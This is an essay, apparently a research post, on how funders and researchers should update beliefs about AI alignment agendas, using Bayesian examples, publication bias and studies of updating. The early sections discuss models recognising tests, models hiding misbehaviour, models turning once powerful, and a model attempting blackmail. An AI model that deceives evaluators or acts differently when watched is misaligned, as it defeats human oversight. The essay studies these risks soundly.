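A researcher who sees a model behave well but also sees signs that it recognised the test should put the chance that it is misaligned above the 40 per cent estimated before the test. The signs cause all of that increase, since the good behaviour alone would lower the estimate to 35 per cent. They are worrying here because misaligned models recognise the test more often than aligned ones. If both recognised it equally often, the signs would only cancel the reassurance from the good behaviour, leaving the estimate at 40 per cent.

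Aligned and misaligned models may be about equally likely to recognise many tests. Souly and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish the institute's simulations of ordinary coding from real use. The most accurate model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were much better at spotting the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that these seemed unusually sensitive or high-stakes. An aligned model could notice that just as easily. With written reasoning turned on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36 per cent, but they often then treated the situation as real.

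These mentions are an incomplete record of when a model recognises a test. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its private reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't recognise any. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into words, can sometimes reveal recognition that the model doesn't mention. If a search finds no misbehaviour but such a tool finds frequent recognition, researchers have a good reason to build a more realistic test. In the example, a test that the model couldn't recognise initially had a 20 per cent chance of revealing misbehaviour. That chance rises to 29 per cent after good behaviour with signs of recognition, which makes a more realistic search a higher priority. It falls to 8 per cent after good behaviour without those signs, which makes such a search a lower priority.

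### Is the case for searching unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues object to people who explain away the good behaviour of current models. They write that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They think it is equally unreasonable to suppose that friendly AI models are secretly hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that a model's claim to be friendly is weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it said such things.

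Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a model's words are weak evidence if training would produce them whether or not the model is misaligned. But they also cite misbehaviour, such as a model attempting blackmail, in support of their theory, so good behaviour in the same test has to count against it. In the worked example, finding misbehaviour raises the probability of the tendency by 60 percentage points, and finding none lowers it by 15. Barnett and colleagues are right to count that 15-point drop, and a supporter of the theory who never lowers their estimate after a null result is making the mistake Barnett and colleagues describe.

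The cookie example doesn't show how likely misalignment was to begin with, though. People trust their colleagues because they know from long experience of human beings that poisoners are rare. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people, so the two sides can start from very different estimates, both lower them after a null result, and still disagree.

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes gives four reasons why a lower estimate may still be too high for comfort:

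- A model may be good at hiding misbehaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong was at hiding his drug use.
- A model may behave well while people have power over it and change once it has power over them, like King Lear's daughters.
- Today's models may lack the abilities that would make deception possible, so that testing them is like studying human medicine only in mice.
- AI far beyond human ability may be as hard to prepare for as a first meeting with extraterrestrials.

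The Armstrong and Lear comparisons show how a misaligned model could pass a test. The other two concern future models, and testing today's models may reveal little about those. All four are reasons to treat a null result as weaker evidence of safety, not as evidence of danger. If a particular search would probably miss the problem even when it exists, the search is also less tractable, and funders have less reason to pay for it. In response, Karnofsky wanted better methods, including interpretability and test models that show early forms of deception.

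Hubinger and colleagues suggested a way to test the suspicion that models are hiding misaligned behaviour. They expected models that deceive badly to appear before models that deceive well, and recommended testing a series of models of gradually increasing ability. If they were right, researchers should catch some clumsy deception before it becomes too skilful to detect. A supporter who accepts this can't explain a null result across the whole series by saying that every model was already an expert at hiding.

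Critics can make the opposite mistake and explain away every example of misalignment that researchers find. One reader of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* predicted that people building AI would dismiss each example as "not real misalignment". Another thought that experiments with heavy prompting weren't very informative, which is often true when they succeed. Suppose we think there is a 40 per cent chance that models have a natural tendency towards deception, and that such an experiment produces deception 95 per cent of the time if they do and 80 per cent of the time if they don't. Success raises the chance of a natural tendency only to 44 per cent, but failure lowers it to 14. Critics who ignore an example because the researchers provoked it should therefore take more notice when provocation fails. Yudelson and Ivanov, for instance, told their models that cheating was evil and rewarded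 them for it anyway. They hoped this would make the models more broadly misaligned, but it didn't.

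## How can a funder keep both results from counting in favour?

Conservation of expected evidence means that a funder's average confidence after a test must equal their confidence before it, but grants depend on whether confidence passes a threshold. A research team that chooses its own test can exploit this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The numbers in that example apply directly to grants.

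### A test designed to win funding

Suppose a funder is 30 per cent confident that an agenda's method is sound, and pays only if confidence is at least 50 per cent. Without a test, the funder turns the agenda down. With a perfect test, the team proposing the agenda would win funding 30 per cent of the time. Its chance rises to 60 per cent with a test that a sound method always passes and an unsound one passes three times in seven. Of 100 such agendas, all 30 sound ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of those that pass are sound, so a pass raises the funder's confidence to 50 per cent, and the funder pays. The other 40 agendas fail, and the funder's confidence in them drops to zero.

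The average is still 30 per cent, as the rule requires. The funder knows why the team chose this test and draws the right conclusion from each result, yet funds 60 of the 100 agendas, half of which are unsound. In the original example, the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent but convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

The team loses no funding if the agenda fails the test, because the funder wasn't going to pay for it anyway. If the agenda already qualified for a grant, a test could only lose the team that grant, so the team would instead prefer no test, or one too weak to change the decision.

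The funder gains nothing from the team's test. Suppose the grant does $2 of good per dollar if the method is sound and none otherwise, while the same money would do $1 of good per dollar elsewhere. After a pass, the grant does an average of $1 of good per dollar, the same as the alternative. A perfect test would raise the funder's average return to $1.30 per dollar, because the funder would back the 30 sound agendas and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

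The funder's simplest defence is to choose the test, or at least to ask how often a hopeless method would pass it. The funder can also commit to a stricter bar, such as paying only when at least 70 per cent confident that the method is sound. The team then has to pick a test that unsound methods pass just 18 per cent of the time. It wins funding 43 per cent of the time, and the funder's average return rises to $1.17. The commitment works only if the funder would still refuse to pay at 60 per cent confidence, when paying would look worthwhile.

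### Results that nobody reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the team has to report whatever it finds, as the law requires of the prosecutor in their example, but researchers often have more freedom. Suppose the team can run the same test up to three times and mention only a pass. An unsound method now gets at least one pass 81 per cent of the time, so 87 of the 100 agendas win funding. A funder who thinks there was only one attempt will still be 50 per cent confident that an agenda is sound after a pass, although only about 35 per cent of the agendas that report one are sound.

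Psychologists have some evidence of how much reporting matters. Most journals decide whether to publish a paper after seeing its results, but for a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and decides before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

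Unpublished failures probably don't explain the whole gap. Researchers can also turn a failure into a success by trying different analyses, and they may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure about. If unpublished failures were the only cause, only about one failure in thirty would reach an ordinary journal. Scheel and colleagues think selective publication and false positives plausibly explain part of the gap, but they don't say how much.

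Whatever the cause, one more success from such a literature is weak evidence. If a funder is 60 per cent confident in a method and expects 96 per cent of published results to be positive, a positive result can't raise their confidence above 62.5 per cent.

A funder can borrow from registered reports by agreeing to pay for an experiment, and to have it published, whatever it finds. *Evaluating negative and null results* (2026), by CoARA, a coalition that wants to reform how institutions assess research, suggests that funders could release the last instalment of a grant even if the final report contains only null results. It also warns that researchers may abandon a study once it starts to go badly, and recommends protecting the time and money to finish it. A funder that does this can still drop a failing agenda by paying in full for the failed experiment and then refusing the next grant.

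### How people change their minds

A funder may react badly even to an honest report of a good test. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a way to detect this without knowing what evidence people saw. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the probability *p* is 50 per cent and zero when the person is certain.

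On average, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty. Let *p*₀ be the probability before a result and *p*₁ the probability after it. Since *p*₁ averages to *p*₀,

average of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² = average of *p*₁² − *p*₀² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − average of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

In the lie-detector example, the funder's confidence goes from 40 per cent to either 60 or 20 per cent. Either change is 0.2, so movement, which is the square of the change, is 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at either 0.24 or 0.16, averaging 0.20, so the average fall is also 0.04.

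This test can reveal mistakes that a check of the average would miss. A funder who overreacts, moving to 70 per cent after a success and 10 per cent after a failure, still averages 40 per cent. But if everyone eventually learns whether the method works, the total movement of a funder who responds correctly will average 0.24, equal to the uncertainty at the start. The overreacting funder's will average 0.30, because they have further to move back when they turn out to be wrong.

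Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters who made 593,218 estimates about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent too much. This was partly a personal habit, since people whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the error in the second half. Prices in a sports betting market moved only about 5 per cent too much. The forecasters had no obvious stake in the events, so they may be a poor guide to funders judging an agenda they have already backed. People do have a stake in their own pay, and Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that people's wage expectations moved more than five times as much as the fall in their uncertainty justified. People also updated more when a wage offer was higher than they had expected.

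A funder could run the same test on their own records. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would require about 13 agendas like the lie detector, each followed until the truth is known. That could take a long time if the claims are about future AI models. Critics accuse supporters of alignment agendas of drifting steadily in one direction, which the test is also poor at detecting. To check for such drift, the funder should average the changes in confidence across many agendas. If the average is clearly above zero, either the estimates or the reporting is wrong.

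People also tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In one experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 500 people saw a card and judged which of two decks it came from. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that people switched from overreacting to underreacting when a card identified the right deck 64 per cent of the time, which means it favoured one deck by about 1.8 to 1. In the earlier example of a method that will probably pass its test, success favours the method by about 1.6 to 1, which is in the range where people overreacted, and failure counts against it by 6 to 1, which is in the range where they underreacted.

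When participants could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A funder with the same habit would pay for many small demonstrations when one demanding test would be more useful. The experiment used exact probabilities, which funders rarely have. But 500 basketball fans made the same kind of mistake when they predicted the result of a game without exact probabilities.

Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied a situation closer to a funder's in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*. They surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the banks ran. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment, then saw invented results and assigned new probabilities. One of these results was two percentage points above or below the effect they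 had expected.

Respondents gave more weight to good news than to bad, although the difference was not statistically clear in every analysis. There was weaker evidence that they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville simulated people with these biases reading six studies of a typical programme. The simulated readers expected it to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the correct estimate was 4.1. They were also overconfident, with a likely range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The researchers' biases were not significantly different from the policymakers', so a funder can't assume that appointing scientists as appraisers will solve the problem.

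In another part of the study, 308 people divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. People who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to them and 5.7 points more to further research. An unclear result can be a good reason to pay for more research, but these people were choosing between aid programmes and had no research agenda of their own to defend.

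Hjort, Moreira and colleagues' *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) reports more encouraging evidence from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations, updated their beliefs when told them, and valued larger studies more. This fits another of Vivalt and Coville's findings, that people respond better to precision when shown the sample size than when shown a confidence interval. A funder could therefore ask teams to report how many models and test questions they used, as well as a margin of error.

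### How AI models change theirs

A funder might ask an AI model to judge the results, since a model has no career that depends on the agenda. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on forecasting, contested questions of value, and deciding whether to accept academic papers. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how confident they were at each step. If the models reasoned well, their initial confidence should not have predicted how their confidence changed.

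The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a model's confidence from its starting confidence. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already leaned towards. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. In paper review it averaged about 0.09. At that slope, a 10-point gap between a model's starting confidence in two papers would grow by almost a point with each step.

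In forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, but He and colleagues found no such link in paper review. They also studied only how models reasoned about the material they were given, and didn't let the models search for new evidence. Because the score measures only the slope, it misses some kinds of bias. A reviewer that raised its confidence in every proposal by five points, regardless of content, would get a perfect score of zero.

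Models given a stream of new data can make the opposite mistake and overreact to it. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five newer models choose batches of experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis, showing them the results of each batch before they chose the next. The models overreacted on every dataset where the team measured their beliefs, and those beliefs shifted most after the first batch.

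Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in both tests of updating. When a measurement overstates a belief, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction. They showed this by simulating an agent that reasoned perfectly, then adding some error to the measurements of its beliefs. Its Martingale Score was −0.035, and their correction brought it back to about zero. Such random errors would have lowered the scores in the 2025 study, so they don't explain why those scores were positive. A funder's records need the same correction, because a person may say 60 per cent on Monday and 55 on Tuesday without having learned anything.

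The chemistry models also tended to pick experiments close to the ones they had already seen, even though exploring came up in 92 per cent of their written reasoning. A funder who let such a model plan an agenda's next experiments might get ones much like those already done. But these were small searches among fixed lists of options, and choosing between research agendas is much less clear-cut.

### Writing the table first

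Before the experiment, the funder should list every possible result and, for each one, write down how likely it is, what the next grant's priority would be, and what they would do. Suppose an agenda's priority is 6, meaning $6 of good per dollar, and the funding bar is 5.

| Result | Chance | Priority of the next grant | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% | 7.2 | Fund |
| Failure | 30% | 3.2 | Stop |
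| Average | | 6.0 | |

The average matches the current priority, and a failure would end the funding. Suppose a supporter instead proposes a priority of 7 after a success and 6.5 after a failure. These average 6.85, so either the current priority of 6 or one of the new figures is wrong. Changing the odds can't help, because any weighted average of 7 and 6.5 is above 6. If the supporter keeps 7 for success, the priority after a failure has to be about 3.7. If they keep 6.5 for failure, the priority after a success has to be about 5.8, and they would have to explain why a success should lower the agenda's priority.

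All the figures must be for the same next piece of work. If the team might switch methods after a failure, the other method needs its own column. Suppose the other method's priority would be 4 after a success and 6 after a failure, for a weighted average of 4.6. The funder would then spend money after either result, but a failure would still count against the original method and end its funding.

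A supporter who knows the rule can satisfy it with estimates of 6.3 after a success and 5.3 after a failure. These average 6, but both are above the bar, so the funder would pay either way. The experiment may be worth running for other reasons, but it has no value of information for this decision, and the funder shouldn't describe it as a test the agenda has to pass.

The team's test in the persuasion example would also pass the check on averages. The funder should therefore add to the table the chance that a hopeless method would succeed. In that example the chance was 43 per cent, so the funder should have asked for a harder test.

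Real experiments can also break down or go unreported, and each of these outcomes needs its own row. If a broken experiment provides no evidence, the figure in its row should be 6, which leaves the average unchanged. The funder has to define "broken" in advance and check successes for it as carefully as failures. A missing report should usually get a figure below 6, because teams with bad results have more reason to keep quiet. If the team knows this beforehand, it also has less to gain by not reporting.

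Events during the experiment may change an agenda's priority for reasons unrelated to the result. The funder should then revise the whole table, including the row for the result that didn't happen. If new dangers double the value of the work, the figures become 14.4 after a success and 6.4 after a failure. The funder can reasonably keep paying after a failure, since 6.4 is above the bar. But the revised table shows that the new dangers are the reason to pay, and that the failure left the agenda with less than half the priority it would have had after a success.

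One person can fill in a table like this by choosing the answers first and working backwards. This is harder if one appraiser estimates the current priority and another fills in the rows without seeing that estimate. If the two disagree, they should resolve the disagreement before the experiment, while neither knows which answer will suit them.

### Forecasts from outside

The chance of success is the easiest figure for an applicant to inflate, but outsiders can check it. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a tool that uses an AI forecaster to estimate what would happen under each funding choice a donor is considering. The tool also tries to account for how other funders would respond. A donor can then compare the chance of a good outcome with and without the grant. This comparison is a better guide to priority than the chance of success alone.

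FutureSearch has used its forecaster on proposals for AI safety work. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and estimated the chance of one chosen outcome, without contacting the applicants. FutureSearch warns that the estimates are not verdicts on the applicants' work, and that the forecaster may give too little weight to a problem that hardly affects that outcome.

The choice of outcome matters. Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, would meet its target only if two qualifying organisations said publicly that they had used its tools in an evaluation. FutureSearch thought many such organisations were already using the tools privately but few would name them, so missing the target will be weak evidence that the tools are no good. Several policy groups faced a similar obstacle, because only official citations of work released after 1 August 2026 would count.

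FutureSearch slightly lowered many of its estimates after comparing the proposals, because governments and AI companies seldom give formal credit to outsiders. If it has to make the same correction in later rounds, it should start with lower estimates.

For an experiment, outside forecasters could predict the result itself. They needn't understand the agenda well enough to say what a success would be worth, since the funder can estimate that. The funder can later compare the forecasts with what happened. Suppose the forecasters gave each of 20 experiments a 70 per cent chance of success, and 19 succeeded. If the forecasts were right and the experiments independent, the chance of at least 19 successes was less than 1 per cent. Probably either the experiments were easier than the funder thought or the teams were hiding failures. In both cases, the funder gave too much credit for each success.

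### When failure should stop the money

In the table, one failure ends the agenda's funding. This kind of stopping rule prevents supporters from finding a new argument after they know the result, but it can abandon many good methods if they usually fail at first. For example, the long-shot method discussed earlier passes its test a quarter of the time if it will scale and about one time in twenty-eight if it won't. The next table gives the share of methods that different rules would abandon, assuming the tests are independent.

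| Stop if the first tests all fail | Good methods abandoned | Hopeless methods abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 75% | 96% |
| 3 tests | 42% | 90% |
| 5 tests | 24% | 83% |

Stopping after one failure would abandon three-quarters of the methods that would have worked. Waiting for five failures would save most of them, but the funder would have to pay for up to five tests of every hopeless method. The right number depends on what the tests cost and how much a working method would be worth, so it is usually better to stop when priority falls below the bar than after some standard number of failures. With a bar of $1, the funder would keep testing the lie detector after one failure but stop after two.

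Slow work suffers most from deadlines such as the two weeks that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers give exploratory projects. A funder can allow for this by choosing an early sign that slow work is progressing and writing down how often a good project would fail to show it. If most good projects wouldn't show the sign in the first year, its absence then should hardly lower the project's priority, but its presence should raise the priority noticeably.

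Stopping rules also give teams a reason to choose easy tests. Suppose the team in the first table replaces its test with one that it has a 95 per cent chance of passing. If a failure would still lower the priority to 3.2, a success can raise it only to about 6.15, compared with 7.2 for the original test. A funder who gives larger grants to agendas with higher priority will give the team less for passing the easy test. But if every agenda above the bar gets the same grant, the team will still prefer the easy test, because it is less likely to lose its grant. In that case, the funder has to set the test or approve it before work begins.

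### What alignment funders do already

Some alignment funders use parts of this approach. In its grant agreement, the UK's AI Security Institute expects the researchers it funds to report progress against financial and non-financial performance metrics and to attend regular progress meetings. Agreeing metrics at the start makes it harder to redefine success later, but missing them counts against an agenda only if it lowers the agenda's chance of further funding. The institute could add an outcome table to the agreement, with a row for each target the team might miss.

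Manifund lets chosen experts make AI safety grants on its behalf. In an appeal for its 2026 programme, it argued that a few successes are enough to show the programme's worth, because this kind of giving relies on occasional big wins. Its main example is the $143,000 that four people gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a larger alignment organisation that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

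Manifund is right that one large success can make up for many failures. But a few successes are weaker evidence about the people choosing the grants, because a worse programme might have had some too. Suppose each grant has a 4 per cent chance of a big success in a good programme and a 1 per cent chance in a poor one. After 50 independent grants, the good programme has an 87 per cent chance of at least one big success and the poor one has a 40 per cent chance. A donor who initially thought the programme equally likely to be good or poor should be 69 per cent confident that it is good if there has been at least one big success, and 18 per cent confident if there has been none.

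A donor who counts the Timaeus grant in Manifund's favour should have been ready to count a lack of such grants against it. The example mainly shows that a larger funder came to share Manifund's opinion, which is some evidence that the research is good but weaker evidence that it will make AI safer. Manifund could make its next appeal more convincing by stating now how many successes it expects from the 2026 grants, what would count as one, and what it will do if there are none.
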